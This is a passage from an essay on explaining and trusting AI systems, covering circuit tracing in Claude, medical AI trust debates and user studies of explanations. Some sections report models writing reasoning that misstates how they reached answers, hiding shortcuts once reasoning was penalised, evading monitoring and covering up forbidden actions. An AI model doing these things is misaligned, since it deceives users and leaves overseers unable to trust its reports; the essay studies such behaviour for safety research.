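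A medical case comes closer to what Holzinger and colleagues wanted. Lindsey and colleagues told Claude about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active. The pregnancy contributed most to those features, followed by the blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the researchers weakened the preeclampsia features, Claude instead suggested asking about poor appetite, a symptom that fits those other disorders.

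A doctor could use an explanation like that because it gives the suspected condition, the findings that pointed to it and the main alternative. But this was a textbook case. In a less clear-cut case, Claude suggested asking about chest pain, and the researchers could not tell from the graph whether it had compared one heart condition with another.

These examples are also ones where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The figure is rough because they were judging their own method when they called an insight "satisfying". The method also takes Claude's attention as given, so it can't explain why the model drew on one part of a prompt and not another. Better tools may raise the share, but the proofs about how much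 computation it takes to find circuits give some reason to expect that part of the difficulty will remain.

Researchers also have not settled on one account of how language models add. According to Lindsey and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark found a version of the Clock method in language models, while Nikankin and colleagues found a "bag of heuristics". Both accounts could be right, either for different models or for different paths within the same model.

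### Models' accounts of their own steps

Unlike the networks people had in mind in 2017, a language model can answer when asked how it did something. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their graph for this longer conversation showed the same features as before, the rough sum and the last digit, rather than the procedure Claude had described.

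The researchers don't find it surprising that Claude's explanation of addition differs from the way it adds. Nothing in training required the two to match. Claude learned to add by having its weights adjusted until it got sums right. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, which describe carrying the 1.

Many models write out their reasoning before they give an answer, and sometimes this reasoning matches the computation inside the model. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64 in one problem, the graph showed that it really had calculated the root of 64. In another problem, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't work out that cosine directly. The prompt included the user's own answer, 4, worked out by hand. Claude wrote 0.8 for the cosine and presented it as a calculation, but the graph showed that it had divided the user's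 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude's value for the cosine changed to fit. In the square root problem, it kept getting 8 for the root of 64 whatever answer they suggested.

These are single examples that the researchers chose, so they don't show how common the problem is. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured it on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and its written reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

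A model can use a hint like that without writing anything down. On a harder task, it might need the written steps to reach the answer, and those steps would probably reveal more. So these percentages don't measure the share of all written reasoning that is honest. They do show that a reason missing from the text may still have influenced the answer.

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which looked like better behaviour, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. They give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

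The 2017 argument's prediction that networks would have difficulty producing explanations is out of date. Language models now produce fluent explanations on almost any subject, without a store of readable rules.

MYCIN's explanations were faithful because they came from the rules behind its advice, but a language model's explanations have no such connection to how it produces its answers. When a user asks Claude how it added two numbers, the same network generates the explanation, and people understand how it does so as little as they understand how it produced the sum. The explanation may not describe anything the network did.

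Claude's explanation can still be useful, even though it misreports how Claude got the answer. Carrying the 1 is a correct way to add 36 and 59, so the user can check each step and has good reason to believe that the answer is 95. The difference between justifying an answer and reporting how the model reached it matters more with a skin lesion. If a model writes that it suspected cancer because of an irregular border, a dermatologist can check that the border is irregular and that irregular borders are a warning sign. Neither check shows whether the border affected the output. Finding out would require changing the border in the image and running the model again, or looking inside the model, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the cosine.

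### From complete accounts to translation

Researchers have mostly tried to break networks into meaningful parts and describe how those parts work together. The largest teams have become less hopeful about doing this completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team at Google DeepMind said it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Nanda, who had worked out the addition network, co-wrote the paper.

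Researchers can sometimes learn something useful about a model by turning its internal activity into words, even without a full account of the mechanism. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, does this by using slopes, averaged over many positions in a text, to read out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version. Because some positions give very noisy slopes, they sort the model's activity into clusters, calculate the slopes for each cluster separately and mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, this version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

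For a prompt like the one about Dallas, a good reading would show the word "Texas" in the middle layers before the model has written anything. That is a modest start on the thought log Chalmers has in mind. But a list of words doesn't show whether the model relied on them, so researchers still need experiments like the swap from Texas to California.

On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey announced a similar change of direction at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to reach.

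Another reason is that written reasoning is becoming less useful as a guide. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. People investigating such an incident want to know what the model was "thinking" when it made that particular decision.

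Lindsey says that translating internal activity into text is going better than the search for complete accounts. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors for deployed models on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

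## Whether trust in a system requires an explanation

Anthropic's team judges its monitors by how reliable they are, although nobody has a complete account of how the monitored models work. Some philosophers and doctors think hospitals could judge a diagnostic network the same way, and that a good enough record would justify trusting it without an explanation. Others think a good record can hide the faults that matter most.

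### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, namely acting on the machine's output. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but rely on it because their employer insists. Trustworthiness is a property of the machine and depends on how well and reliably it performs, whatever anyone thinks of it.

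Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system too much, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

Trust in a system can be right on average and still be badly calibrated. Suppose one photograph in five is blurred, and a program that diagnoses skin lesions is right about 98% of the clear photographs and 58% of the blurred ones, or 90% overall. A doctor working alone is right about 90% of the clear photographs and 70% of the blurred ones.

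| What the doctor does | Clear photographs | Blurred photographs | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the program | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Always follows it | 98% | 58% | 90% |
| Follows it only on clear photographs | 98% | 70% | 92.4% |

If the hospital persuades this doctor to trust the program more, she will do better on clear photographs and worse on blurred ones. It's also easy to raise trust without improving anything. Lee and See cite a study in which a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy. An explanation could have the same effect, so they advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

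They also point out that the best-performing algorithms can be very hard to understand. A simpler and less capable system might therefore give better results in practice, if people can tell when to rely on it.

The doctor in the example doesn't need to know how the program works, though. She only needs its test results for clear and blurred photographs.

### The case for tested reliability

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that people can be justified in believing a result without following how a computer produced it. They were writing about scientific simulations, which take too many steps for anyone to check. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares this to an espresso machine, where a good cup is a reason to expect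 another if the machine is reliable and luck if it isn't.

Durán and Formanek list four grounds for believing that a simulation is reliable:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they give the same result. One team compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people while the other used data on how populations move around.
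- **A history of successes and failures** with similar methods.
- **Expert knowledge**, which they consider rather weak on its own.

Each ground has to be reliable too, and they admit that they can't say where this chain of checks ends.

The list fits networks less well than it fits simulations. Engineers can verify that their training code calculates the slopes correctly, but nobody has written down the rule the network is supposed to learn, so they can't verify the rule it did learn. They therefore have to rely much more on validation.

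In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning and argues that accuracy alone doesn't make a system reliable. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Given one photograph from each group, the network would pick out the criminal about 95% of the time (an AUC of 0.954), compared with 50% for guessing.

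Durán rejects the system anyway, because what counts as a crime depends on law and society, and the network had no connection to research on either. He therefore wants evidence beyond technical performance that the system fits established scientific knowledge and that the relevant communities have tested and debated it.

This gives the right verdict on the face classifier, but it is hard to reconcile with Durán's own definition of a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. If the network could pick out criminals among new people, it would meet that definition whatever criminologists thought. The more serious doubt, which Durán also raises, is whether the network would score as well on other photographs. Examining what it used to classify the faces might help settle this, and Durán accepts that defenders of post-hoc explanations could make this argument.

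### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 papers for *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) and found no consensus on whether medical AI must be explainable, and no trend towards one. They describe the philosopher Alex London, who defends tested reliability, as the figurehead of the side that puts accuracy first. Luciano Floridi, on the other side, would add explainability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics.

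London argued in 2019 that doctors have always used treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. Trials showed that these drugs helped, which was enough reason to prescribe them.

Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is as incomplete as it is in medicine, careful testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation of why something should work.

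Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen find two weaknesses in the comparison with drugs. One is that a drug's effects usually carry over from a trial to ordinary hospitals, while a network's accuracy may not. A network for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many of the photographs unusable. In a similar example from Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology did well in the United States, but only a fraction of its outputs in South Korea and Denmark matched the local doctors' best diagnosis.

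Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors can anticipate such failures if developers disclose what data they used, just as doctors check whether a drug trial included patients like theirs. This works well for differences people know to look for, such as age, but less well when nobody knows which differences affect the network's output.

London's argument has a second weakness. A doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know how the drug works, but she does know why she chose it for this patient. When a black box recommends a treatment, she may know neither how the model works nor why it chose that treatment. London's examples therefore show that people can do without the mechanism, but they are much weaker evidence that people can do without the reasons for a particular choice.

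### Networks that only suggest ideas

Duede doesn't think a network's past accuracy is usually enough to justify a scientific claim, but argues that opacity is harmless when scientists get a claim from a network and then justify it in another way. Philosophers of science call the first step the context of discovery and the second the context of justification.

In Duede's main example, mathematicians suspected a link between the geometry of knots and an algebraic quantity called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so some link probably existed. They then calculated how much a small change in each measurement changed the prediction, identified the three measurements that mattered most, and formed a conjecture from them. After finding counterexamples, they corrected the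 conjecture and proved it. The proof doesn't use the network, so it would be just as sound if the network had been faulty.

Earthquake aftershocks are a harder case, since nobody can prove a theory about them. A network predicted where aftershocks would occur with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. None of the three was among the network's inputs or outputs. Duede argues that geophysicists can test a theory built on these quantities against earthquakes and the laws of physics, without relying on the network.

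Doboszewski and Elder apply a similar idea to images of black holes. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide array of radio telescopes, collects data faster than astronomers can analyse it, and an image from its 2018 observations appeared only in 2024. Neural networks could speed up the analysis. Doboszewski and Elder would trust them only where other methods can independently check the results, and see little need for explanations in those cases. They worry more about the simulations used to train such networks. Astronomers don't fully understand their simulations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, and networks trained on them could reproduce their errors.

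When a network selects skin lesions for biopsy, the biopsy checks every lesion the network flags, so nobody has to rely on the network alone for those. But doctors don't usually biopsy the lesions it classifies as harmless, so a patient with one of those has to trust the network.

### What test accuracy hid in the pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. According to Verma and Gill's (2021) slides about the study, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model based on a weighted sum.

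Another program learned readable rules, and one of them was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, explains that asthmatics died less often because they tended to seek help sooner and because doctors, who considered them to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often put them in intensive care. If a hospital had used this rule to decide whom to admit, it could have denied asthmatics the treatment that was keeping them alive.

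A test on past patients could not have revealed the problem. Suppose 5% of asthmatics died after intensive care, but 25% would have died at home. The hospital records contain only the 5%, so a model that predicts 5% scores better than one that predicts 25%. More records from the same hospitals would only make the 5% look more certain. Testing asthmatics separately, as the hospital could do with blurred photographs, would not help either, because the predictions were correct for asthmatics who received the usual care. The hospital needed to know who would die without that care.

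The researchers decided not to use the network. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, because they could correct it by changing a single weight.

Nobody had found the pattern inside the network. Caruana inferred that the network had "probably" learned it, since the rule-learning program had. He worried more about other bad patterns that the rules had missed. Years later, a more advanced readable model revealed some. According to Caruana (2022), it had learned that a history of chest pain or heart disease also meant a lower risk.

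London draws a different lesson. He argues that the model was right about asthmatics if the aim is to predict who will die under standard care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for something else. He wants developers to specify what a system is for and test it for that use. Caruana agrees about the model, saying it is good for insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

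London is right about what went wrong, but people noticed the problem because they could read a rule that looked absurd. A doctor might have caught it without seeing any model, by asking at the outset how treatment had affected the records. A trial could also have exposed it, but only after doctors had sent some asthmatics home.

Creel has this kind of discovery in mind when she argues that transparency helps scientists detect artefacts, which are results produced by the instruments or the data rather than by the thing under study. The forearms in Google's images of dumbbells are another example. In both cases, people knew which question to ask next because they could see what a model had learned. They couldn't have learned this from accuracy figures, although a full explanation would have been more useful.

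### Whether readable models cost accuracy

If readable models make such faults visible, people could use them instead of networks. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that they should do this whenever the stakes are high. She thinks trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices, and that designers could instead build models that are readable from the start.

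Researchers disagree about how much accuracy would be lost by using only readable models. Caruana says in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare* that the most accurate models usually aren't very readable. But he and his colleagues developed models that add up a separate curve for each input, so a doctor can look at the curve for age or blood pressure, and these models are often as accurate as far more complex ones. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, goes further, arguing that a black box may never be necessary for a high-stakes decision and that most people don't even try to build a readable alternative.

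Blackman and Veerapen answer that readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best readable model can't be better than the best model overall. This is true, but it doesn't settle which model a hospital should buy, because nobody knows which one is best overall. Engineers have to choose a model using limited data, and a complicated model can fit the quirks of that data and then do worse on new patients. Restricting the choice to simpler models can therefore lead to a better one. Blackman and Veerapen reply that engineers have other ways to prevent this, such as holding back some data for testing. But the pneumonia study shows that held-back data can have the same flaw as the rest.

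The answer probably depends on the kind of data. Medical records consist of labelled facts, and a doctor can make sense of a curve for each fact, but a curve for each pixel of a photograph would be meaningless. Rudin thinks readable models could replace black boxes in computer vision too, but readability is harder to achieve there.

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because when those models are less accurate, they miss diseases. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that doctors may prefer a system they can interpret, and that the benefits of any system depend on how doctors and patients use it. In their view, a preference for accurate black boxes could itself be a lethal prejudice. Lee and See described the same trade-off for automation. Comparing models on a test set can't settle the disagreement,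 because what matters is how patients fare when doctors use the models.

### When the doctor and the program disagree

Reliability is also a poor guide when a program and a doctor of similar accuracy disagree. Suppose a program classifies about 90% of lesions correctly and a dermatologist about 88%, their errors are independent, and each must answer either "cancer" or "harmless". When they disagree, the program is right only about 55% of the time. If the program were right 98% of the time and the dermatologist 80%, the program would be right in about 92% of their disagreements, and the dermatologist should nearly always accept its answer.

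*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls this the reconciliation problem. It argues that computational reliabilism solves the problem only when either the system or the expert is demonstrably more reliable than the other, which is rare and hard to establish.

Researchers can also measure the reliability of the doctor and the program together. In the example of the blurred photographs, the doctor who followed the program selectively did better than the doctor or the program alone, a result called complementarity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes treating complementarity as one of several signs that a team's decisions are reliable. This would help a hospital decide whether to adopt the program, but it wouldn't tell the dermatologist what to do about the lesion in front of her unless the hospital also knew in which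 kinds of disagreement the program tends to be right.

An explanation could help her decide. If the program relied on a ruler at the edge of the photograph, she could ignore its answer. But she would first need to know that the explanation was faithful. Schuster and Boge propose two tests in addition to checking that different methods agree. The methods should give different explanations for clearly different cases, and each method on its own should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. The same applies to similar and different networks.

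Popular explanation methods often fail these tests. Schuster and Boge cite a study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's output. Many of the maps looked very similar whether the network was trained or had random weights, so they can't have shown much about what it had learned. Rudin gives an example in which nearly identical maps were offered as explanations for two completely different predictions. Other researchers found that SHAP and LIME rarely agreed.

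These tests can expose a bad explanation, but Schuster and Boge say researchers still have to find out how well passing them indicates that an explanation is correct. In effect, they want evidence that explanation methods are reliable, just as Durán and Formanek want evidence that simulation methods are. So explanations don't remove the need for testing, because people have to test the explanations too.

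### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard than people

Patients rarely ask a dermatologist what happened in her brain when she made a diagnosis. In 2019, John Zerilli and three colleagues argued that people often demand more transparency from machines than from each other, and that this double standard is hard to justify. Human decisions are opaque too, they argued, so the kind of explanation people accept for a judge's sentence should be enough for a machine's decision.

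Blackman and Veerapen make the same complaint about medicine. By one estimate, up to two-thirds of patients have at least one symptom that never gets a biomedical explanation. Doctors also diagnose some diseases only by ruling out everything else. Yet the papers in the review don't treat either as a threat to informed consent. About half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, and doctors follow those too.

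Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli's group that people should sometimes hold algorithms to a higher standard than human decision-makers, for example in automated transport. If a driver hits a cyclist because he thought the road was clear, a court can deal with him without knowing why he failed to see her. If a self-driving car makes the same mistake, every car with the same software may repeat it, and knowing that the car took the road to be clear won't help engineers fix the fault.

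Software is also easier to test because it can be copied. Engineers can run a network on a million recorded scenes, change one detail and run it again, which nobody can do with a driver. This supports holding machines to a stricter standard of testing, but not always of explanation. Any stricter standard also does harm if it leaves a worse decision-maker in charge. On the clear photographs, a hospital that rejected the program and kept the doctor would accept eight more wrong diagnoses in every hundred.

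Blackman and Veerapen conclude that the arguments rule out black boxes that make medical decisions by themselves, but not those that a doctor uses as one piece of evidence among others. They cite research in which clinicians struggled to tell when a program was wrong, and use it to argue that explanations may not help doctors catch errors. The same findings are just as much a problem for their own proposal, which depends on doctors catching those errors.

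## Experiments on how explanations change users' trust

In an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. The experiment thus roughly compares explaining a system's principles with explaining a particular decision.

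ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, reported the results. On a seven-point scale, cognitive trust, or confidence that the process was reliable, averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Affective trust, the emotional side of confidence, rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached the recommendation.

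The release gives a single trust figure for both kinds of explanation, but people who got only a general account of how the AI works were almost as willing to let the ruling stand without appeal as people who got the other kind. This is surprising, because a general account can't show people whether the AI made a mistake in their case.

The experiment measured stated trust and intentions, not reliance. It couldn't measure calibration because it didn't test whether the ruling was right. A higher score is therefore not necessarily an improvement. Courts correct many of their mistakes through appeals, so if an explanation discourages appeals with good grounds as much as those with bad ones, more wrong rulings will stand.

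The researchers think explanations raise trust mainly by making the procedure seem fair. Respect was the strongest factor, accounting for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand the decision. That is a good reason for courts to explain their decisions, although a court that shows this respect can still make the wrong decision.

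Participants in the experiment had nothing at stake, so people in a real case might react differently. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of UK evidence, found no studies of how AI affected people whose own legal matters it had helped to handle.

Another large experiment found no such benefit. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, asked 929 people about four situations in which an AI shared out resources. The result was good or bad for the participant, and people got a little, a moderate amount or a lot of information about the process. The researchers measured stated trust, perceived fairness, acceptance and willingness to use the system. Getting a favourable result had the largest effect on all these measures, and the evidence was against any overall effect of transparency. Esch and colleagues had expected transparency to matter more to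 people who got a bad result. If they were right, that might explain why the two experiments disagree, since everyone in the Dublin experiment had lost.

An explanation can also lower trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested programs that choose their actions using stored beliefs, desires and intentions. People who got a full explanation trusted the program less than people who got none, perhaps because the explanation was too long or complex. Contrastive explanations, which answer "why this and not that?", produced more trust than full ones, but they can address the wrong contrast. One explained why the program had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, and so left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip.

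### Misleading and empty explanations

Testing whether an explanation can make people trust a bad system requires a system they would reject if they understood it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built one in *How do I fool you?*. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a program should use to help judges decide on bail. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, by a clear margin, and most wanted to include earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

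Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a program that used race and gender and ignored the other two facts. It consisted of readable if-then rules, so they could show some students the real rules. Other students saw one of three explanations, which were also lists of rules and gave almost the same answers as the program. Each of the 41 students in this part of the study saw one version and answered yes or no when asked if they would trust the program enough to put it into use.

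| What the students saw | Race and gender included? | Jail terms and missed court dates included? | Same answer as the program | Students who trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four facts | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the facts students wanted | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

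With only about ten students per version, 9.1% and 10% probably represent one student each. The gap between one student in ten and nearly nine in ten is still too large to be due to chance. The experiment again measured stated trust, but here the trust was clearly misplaced, because almost all the students who saw the real rules rejected the program.

An explanation can leave out race and still match the outputs of a program that uses it, because other facts, such as a postcode, can stand in for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an example. Suppose two numbers, x1 and x2, are always equal, and using x2 is forbidden. The program outputs yes whenever x2 is at least 0, but according to the explanation, it outputs yes whenever x1 is at least 0. The explanation matches every output but has low faithfulness, because the program never uses x1.

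The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed only correlations, but the warning evidently had little effect. Letting people ask their own questions might work better. Six other students could explore several explanations, for example by asking how the program treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the program. Six people are too few to show that this approach works in general.

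In the 1970s, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues studied "placebic" information, which has the form of a reason but tells people nothing. An example would be "we refused your loan because your application was unsuccessful". As *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises their work, people notice when an explanation is missing but may be satisfied with an empty one, and they accept less informative excuses when the inconvenience is small. People examine the content carefully only if something gives them a reason to.

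The effect might be weaker for a court ruling, which is more serious than a small inconvenience. But the Dublin researchers only compared giving an explanation with giving none. Without a group that read an empty explanation, nobody can tell how much of the extra trust came from the content of the explanations and how much came from receiving any explanation at all.

### People who could see the formula missed its errors

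People's stated trust in a system is a poor guide to whether they will follow it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues measured both in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). In four online experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a weighted-sum model, a kind that people usually consider readable.

Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts about each apartment (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. All participants saw the same apartments, and on ordinary apartments the two formulas gave the same rounded predictions. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the model was presented. The researchers measured reliance by how far each person's estimate was from the model's prediction.

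In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They were also slightly more confident in its predictions than people who had the eight-fact model as a black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow the predictions more closely. On ordinary apartments, the model alone was more accurate than people who adjusted its predictions, so following it would have improved their estimates.

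The model was bad at pricing unusual apartments because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however many bedrooms there were. It therefore priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one. People who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with 750 people, had the same result. For that experiment, the researchers divided the prices by ten in case New York's high prices had confused participants.

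In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula did no worse than the others. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore suspected that all the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. They tested this on another 800 people. People who made no early estimates were again worse at correcting the mistake if they saw the formula. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference largely disappeared.

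The researchers had found the flaw by using the formula themselves, so the result is less damaging to readable models than it looks. They could see that the formula overvalued extra bathrooms, and they chose apartments that would expose this. People also discovered the asthma problem in the pneumonia study by reading a rule. Reading a model seems to help people who are looking for its faults before anyone uses it, even if the formula distracts someone who just has to price an apartment. The participants were also members of the public doing a short online task, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms anyway.

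### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

Many studies had found that explanations improve people's decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was nearly always much better at the task than the people. Anything that persuaded people to follow the AI more often would therefore have improved their decisions. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people identified 51.1% of reviews correctly on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone identified 87.0%, more than either.

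Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers and ended up with around 100 in each group. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people about 67%.

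For each task, one group saw the AI's answer and its confidence in that answer, while other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases, chosen either by LIME or by a person. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person. The researchers paid participants extra for accuracy and used their decisions to measure how much they relied on the AI.

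People and the AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words supporting the answer. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations tended to make people rely more on the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

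Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could recognise these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors made participants more careful.

They also tried to discourage people from accepting doubtful answers. When the AI's confidence was low, one version also gave reasons for the AI's second choice. People agreed with the doubtful answers less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because knowing an answer is doubtful isn't enough to find the right one. Still, people liked this version. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw it with phrases highlighted by a person found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

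### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, although not always consciously. This differs from the usual explanation for these results, which is that people are lazy or too trusting. Over-reliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Accepting an answer takes almost no effort, whereas avoiding mistakes requires solving the problem alone or checking the AI's answer.

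In a simple version of this account, suppose the AI is wrong one time in five and anyone who checks always finds the right answer. If a right answer pays 50 cents, checking earns a person an extra 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents on average. If it pays one cent, checking earns only an extra fifth of a cent. A person should check only if they would make the effort for less than the average gain.

An explanation can change this calculation by making the answer easier to check. If a problem takes a minute to solve and the AI's explanation takes a minute to read carefully, the explanation saves no time, and people who would have accepted the answer without it will still do so. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments were like this. If the problem takes ten minutes and the explanation lets people check the answer in ten seconds, far more of them should check it.

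The researchers tested this account on 731 people using mazes, each with four possible exits. A simulated AI named one exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw a highlighted path to that exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The first study, with 340 people, used mazes of three sizes. Highlighting the path made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in the 25-by-25 mazes, so the results only partly supported their account.

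The form of the explanation also mattered. Other participants got the same path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They over-relied on the AI more than people who saw the path highlighted, and about as much as people who got no explanation. In a small follow-up, the highlighting turned blue after the path went through a wall, making the mistake hard to miss. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong answer.

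In a study of 114 people, participants over-relied on the AI less when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the final study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow, and on explanations of harder mazes. These results support the idea that people weigh effort against reward, and they are hard to account for if explanations simply make people trust the AI more.

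Another way to make people check an AI's answers is to force them to think. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that tested designs meant to do this, for instance by making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. People accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Making answers easier to check is better in principle because it can help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

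But mazes are an unusually favourable case. An unbroken path proves that an exit is correct, however the AI found it, and is quick to check, like solutions to the NP problems described earlier. No similar check exists for a photograph of a skin lesion. A dermatologist can quickly see that a program has highlighted an irregular border, but she still has to do her original task of deciding whether the lesion is cancer. The simulated AI's explanations also revealed its errors whenever it was wrong, while in Bansal's logic questions people read a plausible argument for the wrong answer.

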